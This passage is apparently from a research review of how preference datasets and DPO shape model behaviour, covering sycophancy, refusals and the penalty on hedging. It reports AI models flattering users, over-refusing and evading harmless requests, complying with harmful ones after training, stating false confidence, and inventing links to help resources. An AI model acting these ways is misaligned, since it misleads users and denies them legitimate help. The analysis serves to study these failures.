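A dataset can also reward flattery on one kind of prompt while looking neutral on average. Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, contains a cluster of physics prompts on which the labels favour flattering replies. The stronger model may have praised users on these prompts more often than the weaker one did, which could produce this pattern even if no rater liked the flattery. In the pairs labelled by an LLM judge, the judge's bias may also have contributed.

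A policy that recognises physics questions could learn to flatter only the people who ask them. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models, the standard of judgment similarly depended on the type of prompt. A benchmark built from opinions and personal advice would probably miss this flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days after users complained that it was sycophantic. This is the best-known case of a flattering model, though it did not involve open preference data. Cheng and colleagues cite the withdrawal as an example of how sycophancy can go unnoticed until after a model's release.

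In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a follow-up that May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The episode therefore involved user feedback, and it fits the idea that people sometimes reward agreement when they rate replies to their own messages. It is not evidence about open DPO data, because a thumbs-up rates one response instead of comparing two, as a preference pair does, and because OpenAI combined the ratings with other private reward signals. Outside researchers cannot examine that data to see what it favoured or how much it contributed.

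## Refusals

Raters who like agreement might be expected to penalise refusals, and some do so heavily. Other raters rewarded refusals in datasets whose builders wanted a model that turns down dangerous requests. Whether a refusal is a fault depends on the request, so, as with agreement, we can't tell from the response alone.

### Refusal, deflection, partial compliance and over-refusal

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. A refusal states that the model won't help. A deflection avoids the request without saying no, perhaps by remarking that modern cars have good locks. Partial compliance gives some of the help, such as recommending a locksmith, but withholds the rest, such as how to open the lock.

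These terms describe the response, but over-refusal also depends on the request. It means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means stopping a program. The locked car is a harder case. Most people who ask are probably locked out of their own car, but a thief could use the same answer, so two careful raters could disagree about whether a refusal was excessive.

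Real responses are often hard to classify. Oprea and Bâra print a pair from HH-RLHF in which the user wants pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The rejected response doubts that it can do exactly that, then suggests filling the student's locker with dog poop. The chosen response recommends tricking a gullible person into handing over a wallet or phone. In another pair, the chosen response begins "No, sorry!" and then defends its list of pranks. A program that searches for apologies and phrases like "I don't think I can" would wrongly count the first pair's rejected response and the second pair's chosen response as refusals. If it searched the whole conversation instead of the final reply, it would also count refusals from earlier turns, which the chosen and rejected records share. A claim that most HH-RLHF responses are refusals is therefore hard to trust without checking how the refusals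 were detected.

Both responses in the "nerd" pair help with the prank, so we can't tell from the label whether the annotator would have preferred a refusal.

### Why a count of refusals says little

Even a perfect detector would not solve the main problem. Two hypothetical datasets each contain 1,000 pairs, 500 with harmful prompts and 500 with harmless ones. In every pair, one response refuses and the other complies.

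| | Refusal chosen, harmful prompts | Refusal chosen, harmless prompts | Refusal chosen, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Dataset B | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

Refusals win half the time in both datasets, so the overall win-rate change is zero. In dataset A, the labels favour refusal by 80 points on harmful prompts and disfavour it by 80 points on harmless ones, as a developer would want. In dataset B, the labels favour neither refusing nor answering on either kind of prompt. If we swapped dataset A's first two columns, the total would still be 500, but training on the labels would teach a model to answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

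Pairs in which both responses refuse distort the count further. Adding 2,000 of them to dataset A would raise the share of refusals among chosen responses from 50% to 83% without changing which response the labels favour when only one refuses.

Oprea and Bâra trained reward models on HH-RLHF with and without extra information about each response. For their best model, adding a refusal indicator raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.76, the smallest gain from any of the four features they tried. Adding a toxicity score raised it to 0.80. The small gain from the refusal indicator is consistent with refusing helping on some prompts and hurting on others, because the indicator ignores the request. But the reward model also receives the text of the responses, so it may already have detected most refusals without the indicator.

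Bhalla and colleagues deal with the problem by grouping preference pairs before they look for a preference. One of their methods uses SAE features to find prompts that share a theme, such as requests for taboo fiction. For each pair $i$, they calculate a score $u_i$, which is positive when the chosen response shows more of some feature than the rejected one does. They then compare the pairs in the themed group $S$ with all the others:

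$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in S}(u_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin S}(u_i)$$

A high $\Delta$ for refusal may indicate a useful safeguard when the prompts are unsafe, but when they are ordinary requests for advice, it suggests that the data could teach over-refusal.

However, $\Delta$ only compares unsafe prompts with the rest of the dataset. If $u_i$ averages −0.30 across the rest of the dataset and −0.10 on unsafe prompts, $\Delta$ is +0.20, even though the labels still disfavour refusals on the unsafe prompts. Determining whether a dataset rewards refusing harmful requests also requires the average $u_i$ on unsafe prompts.

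### Refusals in five datasets

The features that Movva and colleagues found come closer to separating the two kinds of refusal, because some of their descriptions include what the user wanted. The table reverses some signs so that a positive number always means the labels favour declining. The last column multiplies the win-rate change by how often the feature occurs, to give a rough estimate of the net effect in 1,000 pairs. Raw counts would differ because the win-rate changes are adjusted for length.

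| Dataset | What the response declines to do | Win-rate change for declining | Share of pairs | Net wins for declining per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfil a harmful request | +34 | 27% | +92 |
| HH-RLHF | Engage with a violent or illegal request | +14 | 9% | +13 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfil a request that violates content guidelines | −10 | 15% | −15 |
| PRISM | Give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% | −28 |
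| Chatbot Arena | Fulfil the user's request, of whatever kind | −31 | 16% | −50 |

A refusal wins about 67% of the relevant pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and about 35% in Arena, where refusal has the largest effect of any feature. The exact behaviour varies between rows because each SAE learned its own features. PRISM's row in particular concerns opinions, which few people would consider dangerous for a model to give.

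The HH-RLHF labels reward refusing violent or illegal requests by 14 points, but they penalise a broader feature, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly, by the same amount. The broader feature occurs in 23% of pairs. Multiplying effect by frequency gives a net loss of about 32 wins per 1,000 pairs for the broader feature, against a gain of 13 for the refusals. A model that can recognise violent requests could learn both preferences, while one that can't would be trained more strongly towards answering. However, the two features may overlap, and the broader one includes plain uncertainty as well as deflection.

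The PKU-SafeRLHF labels similarly penalize unhelpful brevity. A response loses 30 points for giving advice on how to commit or conceal wrongdoing, and a brief reply without explanation or guidance loses 28, even after adjustment for length. The labels therefore don't reward every refusal, but one that explains why it declines the request avoids both penalties.

In PRISM, responses gained 44 points for giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging the prompt. Participants also preferred a neutral, formal tone by 9 points. These results and the penalty for withholding an opinion suggest that participants wanted the model to discuss abortion or religion without campaigning for a side.

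The Tulu 3 result is surprising because the mixture's developers included safety prompts. But Movva and colleagues analysed the mixture as a whole, so the labels in its safety portion could favour refusals while the rest of the data outweighs them. The figure of −10 therefore doesn't show how the developers labelled their safety data.

### Instructions, volunteers and provocative prompts

Some of these differences come from the instructions annotators received. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that annotators for the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF chose the more helpful response. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the rejected one.

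This procedure teaches a model what to avoid, but it gives few examples of a good answer to a bad request. If one response explains how to pick a lock and the other is "I can't answer that", the evasive one is less harmful, so it becomes the chosen response even if nobody likes evasiveness. Bai and colleagues recognised this gap and hoped for data in which the model would engage with such a user and explain its objection, more like a skilled negotiator.

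Later that year, another Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), reported that the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The researchers attributed this to annotators rewarding evasive replies to harmful prompts. They replaced the human harmlessness labels with choices made by a language model that followed written principles, and aimed for an assistant that would explain its objections. They told people comparing the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses.

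HH-RLHF does contain some examples of the better kind of answer, which addresses the risk and still offers help. In one pair from Oprea and Bâra's paper, neither response refuses. The user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The chosen response suggests that they may be drinking to cope with stress and recommends deep breathing or mindfulness, while the rejected one says it is glad that they are enjoying their alcohol.

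Later safety datasets were designed to keep the two standards apart. PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so that a safe but useless reply could score well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness. This separation helps only if developers preserve it. DPO requires a single winner per pair, and Movva and colleagues used a version of the dataset that had already combined the judgments into one label. The large bonus for refusing in the table results partly from how that version weighs harmlessness against helpfulness.

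How LLM judges treat refusals also depends on which qualities they score. GPT-4 did not score UltraFeedback's responses for harmlessness. It did score them for instruction-following and helpfulness, and a refusal will usually do badly on both, whatever the request. This may be one reason the labels in the Tulu 3 mixture, which includes UltraFeedback, favour compliance, although nobody has broken the figure down by component.

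Arena has no common standard of this kind, and the person judging a refusal is usually the person who wanted the answer, whereas an HH-RLHF annotator who asked about a crime had no use for the instructions. Some Arena visitors also come to test what models will do, and for them a refusal is a failed test.

The prompts affect which refusals appear in the data. HH-RLHF's harmlessness annotators tried to provoke harmful replies, and PRISM's instructions encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects. The datasets differ in their prompts, raters and instructions, so the win-rate changes can't show how much each contributed. If HH-RLHF's annotators labelled the Arena pairs and still disfavoured refusals, the prompts would be the more likely explanation for the changes.

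### Annoyance at over-refusal in Arena

The Arena result may reflect a reasonable complaint. People who ask for a murder mystery or the right dose of a common medicine get nothing from a model that refuses, so a vote for its rival is the correct label. If so, the 31-point penalty is useful evidence of over-refusal, and correcting it would make models worse.

The strongest examples don't support this reading well. In the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, Movva and colleagues found that the refusals were mostly appropriate responses to toxic requests. Voters almost always preferred the other response, which often contained unsafe content.

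Movva and colleagues print excerpts from four of these pairs, all requests for fiction and none involving practical instructions for a crime. One asks for a scene that dwells on the bodily functions of a cartoon character whom the refusing model describes as a minor. Another asks for a clearer account of a forbidden relationship between a woman and her dog. Many developers would want a model to decline both. In a third, a journalist interviews a plane crash survivor who has evidently eaten the other passengers. The winning response only hints at the cannibalism, and some readers would call the refusal excessive. Movva and colleagues classify the winning response as unsafe, so their label covers material that ranges from abusive to merely tasteless.

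The extreme cases also aren't typical of all the refusals behind the 31-point figure. Refusals win about 35% of the time overall but almost never at the top of the feature's range, so they must win much more often in the remaining pairs. An LLM judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of the Arena pairs, but the feature was active in 16%. At least 45% of the pairs with the feature therefore contain something milder than an open refusal, such as a deflection or a partial answer. We don't know how many of these involved harmless requests.

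Another result suggests that dislike of refusals is only part of the explanation. Avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay lowered an Arena response's win rate by 14 points, and the effect stayed the same when Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal. Some voters apparently preferred the sexual content to a tamer answer that still complied. But a related feature, producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, raised the win rate by only 1 point. It isn't clear why the effects differ so much when the features' descriptions sound alike, but the descriptions are short and may miss what separates the features.

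Evidence from outside this study is also mixed. Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method in which a language model proposes principles to explain the labels, did not find the preference for unsafe responses in Arena. Movva and colleagues say another team, which grouped the prompts differently, did find votes at odds with safety. They also cite earlier work in which preference training on Arena data made models less safe.

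A model can learn a preference against refusals from votes, whatever the voters' reasons. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It picked the right response 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A score that far below chance means the model had learned to favour unsafe responses. Relabelling the most extreme refusal pairs largely corrected this. It also changed the scores of 16 of 30 models on the Arena leaderboard by at least 50 points, so developers competing for rank have a reason to make their models refuse less.

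None of this measures how voters treat unjustified refusals. For that, researchers would have to draw a random sample of Arena pairs with one refusal, have people judge whether each request was harmless, and calculate the refusals' win rate separately for harmless and harmful requests. This would produce a real version of the table for datasets A and B. If refusals lost heavily on harmless requests and did well on harmful ones, the complaint would be justified and the votes would mostly be safe to use. The examples at the top of the feature's range suggest that refusals would not do well on harmful requests.

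### What DPO did to refusals

Bhalla and colleagues compared refusals in four models after SFT and again after DPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B on the 259,922 pairs in Dolci Instruct DPO, and Llama 3.1 70B on a Tulu 3 preference mixture of about 337,000 pairs. They made the DPO models themselves by reproducing the Allen Institute's training, so the findings may not apply exactly to the released versions.

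They used three sets of prompts:

- HarmBench contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse.
- A set of benign requests from the WildTeaming project should get an answer.
- XSTest measures over-refusal with safe requests that look unsafe.

After DPO, the models refused fewer harmful requests than their SFT versions had. They also refused fewer harmless requests, including those that merely looked unsafe. The direction of change was broadly the same across model families. In one example, the SFT model refused an unsafe request and redirected the user, while the DPO model largely complied but added disclaimers.

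The team reports these changes as percentages of each SFT model's score, so equal percentages can represent very different numbers of requests. A 10% fall could mean a drop from 90% to 81% on harmful requests, or from 10% to 9% on harmless ones.

A fall in refusals of both harmful and harmless requests looks more like a change in willingness to answer than an improvement in judgment. A model that refuses requests above some threshold of estimated danger would refuse fewer of both kinds if the threshold rose. If DPO had made the model better at telling the two apart, it could have answered more harmless requests without also answering more harmful ones.

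Whether a drop in refusals is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage the answers do. As an invented example, suppose that DPO lowers refusals from 90% to 80% on harmful requests and from 20% to 12% on harmless ones, and that 1 request in 100 is harmful. For every 10,000 requests, the model then answers 10 more harmful ones and 792 more harmless ones, or about 79 avoided over-refusals for each additional harmful answer. That might be a good trade if the harmful answers are rude jokes, but a terrible one if they help someone make a weapon. Benchmark scores alone don't show what share of a deployed model's requests will be harmful.

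The Dolci result could arise without anyone judging refusals, because in many of Dolci's pairs the chosen response is the one from the larger of two Qwen3 models. If the larger model refused 30% of harmful requests and the smaller one 50%, independently of each other, exactly one of them would refuse in half the pairs. In those pairs, the refusal would be the rejected response 70% of the time and the chosen response 30% of the time, a gap of 40 points.

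Bhalla and colleagues don't report the two generators' refusal rates, so this remains a hypothesis. They found Dolci pairs that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and the rejected response in these pairs is sometimes a refusal. Dolci also includes pairs ranked by an LLM judge, which could have contributed. Other researchers have traced a loss of refusals in OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, to particular training pairs.

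The Tulu 3 labels favoured fulfilling requests that violate content guidelines, and the 70-billion-parameter model refused fewer harmful requests after training on such data. The match is suggestive but loose, because Movva and colleagues examined the mixture made for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, not the one used for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Removing the preference pairs that weaken refusals may not be enough to restore them. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci made Llama 3.1 8B more willing to write what they call questionable fan fiction. After they filtered out pairs that matched certain patterns, DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. The SFT data contained many more similar examples, and they suspect that the remaining preference pairs strengthened a tendency the model already had. Of the methods they tried for the wider safety problem, changing the reward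 for refusals worked most consistently.

After DPO, the Llama model also included more links to outside resources for help in its answers on sensitive topics. The researchers checked the links by hand and found that the model had invented almost all of them.

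## Definite answers and the penalty on uncertainty

A response can avoid a definite answer without refusing, by staying vague, qualifying every claim, asking a question back or declining to take a side. Several studies have found that raters penalise such responses, which is one common explanation for overconfident models, though preference labels differ between these behaviours.

### Four kinds of definiteness

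Suppose a user asks, "Should I let my cat outdoors?" A model could reply, "It may depend on where you live. Is there a busy road nearby?" This reply is vague and hedged, asks a question and takes no side. Each of the following replies is more definite in only one respect:

- Giving specifics: "She may need a microchip, vaccinations and a few weeks indoors first. Is there a busy road nearby?"
- Omitting hedges: "Outdoor life has benefits and dangers. Is there a busy road nearby?"
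- Not asking a clarifying question: "It may depend on where you live."
- Taking a side on a contested matter: "I lean towards keeping cats indoors, though I could be wrong. Is there a busy road nearby?"

Real responses often combine these features. "Keep her indoors, because cars and other cats injure cats that roam" has all four, and a rater who picks it could be rewarding any of them. The features also cause problems under different conditions. Specifics do harm when they are false, and so does omitting a hedge when the answer is less certain than it sounds. Skipping the question about the road is a mistake only if the user's reply would have changed the advice.

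### What the labels favour

Movva and colleagues found features of all four kinds. The table reverses some signs so that a positive number always means the labels favour the more definite response. As before, the win-rate changes are estimated with length held constant.

| Kind | Dataset | What the more definite response does | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifics | Community Alignment | Gives concrete suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | +36 | 24% |
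| Specifics | Reddit | Gives concrete guidance instead of anecdotes or encouragement | −10 | 18% |
| No hedges | Chatbot Arena | Avoids cautious, noncommittal framing | +21 | 22% |
| No hedges | HH-RLHF | Answers directly instead of expressing uncertainty or deflecting | +14 | 23% |
| No hedges | PRISM | Answers instead of expressing uncertainty | +10 | 12% |
| No hedges | Reddit | Gives an unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
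| No hedges | Community Alignment | Doesn't make the answer depend on the user's circumstances | −1 | 12% |
| No question | HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |
| No question | Tulu 3 mixture | Doesn't ask when information is missing | −4 | 11% |
| Takes a side | PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |

The labels penalise hedging in four of the five datasets with a row for it. A cautious, noncommittal response wins about 40% of the time in Arena, and one that expresses uncertainty or deflects wins about 43% of the time in HH-RLHF. The labels don't consistently favour or penalise the other kinds of definiteness.

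The kind of question probably explains much of this. HH-RLHF's helpfulness annotators brought requests to an assistant, so a reply that deflected didn't give them what they had asked for. Many Reddit posts ask for practical advice, but most people who vote on the replies will never act on them, so a confident mistake does the voters little harm.

PRISM participants gave lower ratings to responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering, even though they were discussing contested subjects, on which a firm opinion from a chatbot can seem presumptuous. The lower ratings fit their dislike of refusals to give an opinion.

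In Community Alignment, many users asked for recommendations, and the right choice often depended on the person. An answer that says so may be more accurate than one that doesn't. One annotator praised a response for recommending one level of language skill for everyday jobs and a higher level for senior or research roles, and called a rival response "too strict". The near-zero average may combine cases like this, where the qualification was useful, with others where "it depends" gave the user no useful information.

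Clarifying questions also have mixed results. HH-RLHF labels favour direct advice by 7 points, but a narrower feature in the same dataset, asking for clarification instead of giving advice, is associated with a 3-point gain. On Reddit, concise advice that neither asks for clarification nor elaborates gains 31 points, but we can't tell whether voters liked the brevity or the lack of a question.

The explanation based on question type fits the numbers, but the datasets also differ in their raters and responses. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results mainly describe hedging on questions with no single right answer. We can learn less from them about factual questions, where a missing hedge can make a user believe something false.

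Even so, Movva and colleagues see a risk in the HH-RLHF result. A model is meant to learn to help where possible, but it could instead learn the simpler rule of never sounding unsure.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

The early studies of this problem tested whether confident wording affects how people judge an answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) began by measuring how much different errors matter to raters. Crowdworkers checked 900 outputs (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored the outputs' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because a refusal is obvious while checking a fact takes work.

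In the second experiment, the researchers varied the models' tone by adding hidden instructions to answer in either a cautious, uncertain way or an authoritative, persuasive one. Different groups of crowdworkers rated the assertiveness, quality and errors of 1,500 outputs. Since the instructions could also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

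Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness and quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), but good answers may also sound more assertive because the model has more information to give. The instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison of errors, but the remaining cautious answers could still be less useful. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain how to make regular gin. A rater may score that reply poorly because it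 doesn't provide the recipe, rather than because it sounds modest.

The finding about missed errors is therefore more informative than the correlation. It also has a weakness, since the researchers who supplied the reference judgments had the hypothesis in mind, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. Still, if raters overlook more mistakes when the writing sounds sure, false confidence can enter preference data even when every rater values the truth.

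### The dislike of expressed uncertainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the preference labels in four datasets used to train an open reward model: HH-RLHF, the WebGPT comparisons, a set of judgments on summaries and a synthetic instruction dataset. They used patterns developed from model outputs to mark which texts contained hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and which contained statements of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain".

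| Wording | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contains a statement of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Statements of certainty were slightly less common in the chosen texts, although Zhou and colleagues had expected them to be more common. In direct comparisons, text that expressed neither certainty nor uncertainty won about 9% more often than text that expressed either, and hedged text won 8% less often than text that stated certainty. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. The results also suggest that annotators prefer answers that don't mention confidence.

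These differences are small, and few texts contain either kind of wording. But DPO could enlarge them, as Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy shows. Suppose the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies in that formula depends only on whether a response has a hedge, and is the same for every prompt. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of hedging are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{4.47/5.02}{95.53/94.98}\right)^{10} \approx 0.30$$

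A model that hedged 20% of its answers would then hedge about 7%. Real training stops well short of this ideal, and wording varies with the prompt, so this example illustrates scale and is not a forecast. Still, it shows why we can't dismiss a gap of half a percentage point as small.

Scores from the reward model trained on these datasets showed a much clearer preference. Zhou and colleagues used the model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a plain statement with the average score would beat a hedge with the average score more than 99% of the time. However, the replies consisted of openings such as "I think it's", so the test doesn't show how the model would score a full answer that explains which parts are uncertain.

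The third piece of evidence is a comparison of models at different stages of training. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express their confidence. The base models and a GPT-3 version with only supervised fine-tuning hedged more often than they stated certainty, while the models trained with RLHF did the opposite.

This may seem odd, because neither the labels nor the reward model favoured statements of certainty over plain answers, but the prompts may explain it. The model was instructed to express how confident it was, which a plain answer does not do. If it had learned to avoid hedges, it would have been left mostly with statements of certainty.

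### Correct solutions with visible second thoughts

Models can also express doubt while working towards an answer. A model that writes "Wait, let me check that" and redoes a step is backtracking, even if it finishes with a definite result. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) tested whether preference labels would discourage backtracking when both solutions in a pair reach the right answer.

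The researchers took 50 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten solutions to each question. Among the correct solutions, the researchers looked for one with backtracking and one without. They asked another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to act as an annotator and compare the two. No people took part in the comparison, so it is evidence about an LLM judge.

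The table shows how often the judge preferred the solution without backtracking. The detailed instructions asked for helpful, truthful and correct answers, and warned against rambling. The short ones asked only which solution was better.

| Comparison | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short direct solution against long backtracking one | Detailed | 52% | 78% |
| Short direct solution against long backtracking one | Short | 70% | 94% |
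| Shortest solution of each kind | Detailed | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest solution of each kind | Short | 70% | 78% |

Comparing the shortest solution of each kind reduces the difference in length but doesn't remove it. The preference on MATH remains in this comparison. The LiveBench result with detailed instructions is much weaker, since a 56% win rate over at most 50 pairs could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, preferred the direct solutions 72–78% of the time when used as the judge.

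In any single pair of correct solutions, the judge reasonably prefers the one without backtracking because it is easier to read. But the comparison leaves out every question on which backtracking corrected an answer that would otherwise have been wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe backtracking as a compromise candidate, like a politician who is few voters' first choice but would serve the whole electorate well.

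Suppose a direct method solves 70 of 100 problems, and a method that backtracks solves the same 70 and 15 more. Suppose also that a judge always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, and prefers the direct solution 75% of the time when both are right or both are wrong. The direct method then wins about 64 of the 100 comparisons. DPO on these pairs would push the model towards the less accurate method unless the model could tell in advance which problems needed backtracking.

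Models seem to be poor at telling when doubt is warranted. Zhao and colleagues examined solutions by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and found that the vast majority of its backtracking corrected no error. They used only ten questions, and Gemini classified the cases with light checking by the researchers. If the pattern holds more generally, much of the visible doubt in a good reasoning process corrects nothing, but a model may still need it to catch the few mistakes that matter.

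### Calibration, and how labels can damage it

Whether a model should sound less sure depends on how often it is right. Calibration is the match between the two. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states 90% confidence in each, but only 70 are correct. The model is overconfident by 20 points. If it gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 55 are correct, the gap for that group is 5 points. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error:

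$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $b$ is a group of answers with similar confidence, $n_b$ is the number of answers in the group and $N$ is the total number of answers. The terms $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The two groups in the example are the same size, so the error is 12.5 points.

Confidence statements can have low calibration error and still not be useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell which answers to check.

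Zhou and colleagues gave four-option questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2. When the models expressed certainty, they were right only 53% of the time, far less often than their wording implied. When they hedged, they were right 32% of the time. Their expressed confidence was badly calibrated but still informative, because the hedged answers were less reliable. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

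Preference labels could in principle improve calibration by rewarding hedges on answers that are probably wrong. Take two responses that give the same answer, one with a hedge and one without. Suppose a rater who thinks the answer is right picks the unhedged response 70% of the time, and one who thinks it is wrong picks the hedged response 70% of the time. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right. If the raters notice every error, the labels favour the unhedged response when $p$ is above one half and the hedged response when $p$ is below it, which is a crude rule but one that encourages better calibration.

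Now suppose that raters miss a share $m$ of the errors. For $m$ up to one half, the labels favour leaving out the hedge whenever

$$p > \frac{0.5 - m}{1 - m}$$

If raters miss a quarter of the errors, this happens at any $p$ above one third. If they miss half, it happens whenever $p$ is above zero, so the labels reward confidence even on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. The raters' only fault in this example is that they miss errors; they don't dislike hedges as such. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that raters miss errors more often when the answer sounds sure.

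Removing hedges makes a model's plain answers less trustworthy, even if its knowledge doesn't change. For example, a model might give 60 plain answers, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 hedged answers, of which 12 are right. If training strips the hedges from a random half of the hedged answers, the model would be expected to give 80 plain answers, of which 57 (71%) are right.

Users probably won't notice the change by themselves, because they tend to read plain statements as certain. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 participants saw the start of a chatbot's reply to a hard question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty.

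### After preference training

The evidence on trained models mostly concerns RLHF. Besides the shift that Zhou and colleagues saw between training stages, Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in much more than their preference training.

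In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the reward models used for PPO, and reported that these models favoured responses that stated high confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. This goes further than Zhou and colleagues' result, in which plain statements scored highest. However, Leng and colleagues tested numerical confidence scores attached to answers, while Zhou and colleagues tested openings such as "I'm certain it's", and a reward model could treat the two differently.

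A reward model's bias can reach a DPO-trained model only indirectly, through pairs that a developer filtered with the reward model or through the labels that taught it the bias. Zhou and colleagues expect biased labels to cause trouble under DPO too, but they infer this from the data, since their comparison of training stages included no DPO models. Movva and colleagues cite the same study as support for the view that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. The comparison can't isolate the effect of HH-RLHF, because the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models differed from their earlier versions in more than exposure to one dataset.

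To measure the effect of DPO itself, researchers would have to ask a model the same factual questions after SFT and again after DPO, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy. They would need to record accuracy, stated confidence and the rate of hedging separately. If accuracy rose by 5 points and confidence by 10, for example, the model would be more accurate but also more overconfident. Calibration error could also fall because the model had become more accurate, even if it expressed uncertainty no better.

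### Are raters right to penalise hedges?

One objection is that many hedges protect the model from blame and tell the user nothing, so raters who mark them down are improving the data. Hosking and colleagues give an example. When asked for a sloe gin recipe with no instruction about tone, Llama 2 Chat warned that making it might not be legal everywhere and that some recipes could contain toxic ingredients, but gave no recipe. The features Movva and colleagues found also group hedging with deflection or disclaimers, so the penalties of 14 points in HH-RLHF and 21 in Arena could apply largely to responses like this one.

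PKU-SafeRLHF hints at the same pattern. Its labels favour a definite answer over hedging or refusing by 9 points, but they also favour tentative wording over direct assertion by 3 points. This would make sense if raters objected to getting no answer but didn't mind a careful one. Neither figure is secure, because only 7 of the dataset's 16 features predicted the labels reliably, and seven features had larger effects than these two.

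The objection is probably right about many individual pairs, but a model can still learn the wrong lesson from them, because the labels used in DPO don't record why a hedged response was rejected. If nine in ten hedges in a dataset are empty and the tenth is a real warning, the model may learn to drop all ten. The same happens with backtracking. A judge has a good reason to prefer the direct solution in most pairs, but the model loses a habit that it sometimes needs.

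Hedges can also be useful when wrong answers are hedged more often than correct ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which participants saw 50 answers about capital cities, one at a time. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look up the answer instead. Half the answers were wrong, so relying on every answer would have given a score of zero.

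With one group, the chatbot always sounded certain when it was right and hedged when it was wrong, and participants made the right decision 97% of the time. With a second group, it was confidently wrong in five of the first 20 rounds. Their accuracy was 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the last 30, although the chatbot had stopped making such mistakes. A third group saw five correct answers with needless hedges, and their accuracy rose from 66% early on to 98%.

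By this measure, false confidence did more lasting damage than excess caution. The experiment used a simplified chatbot whose hedges were far more reliable than those of real chatbots. It had 25 participants per group, and the researchers dropped the lowest scorers to remove careless responses. But the game tested whether the wording helped people decide, rather than just recording which reply they liked, as a preference vote does.

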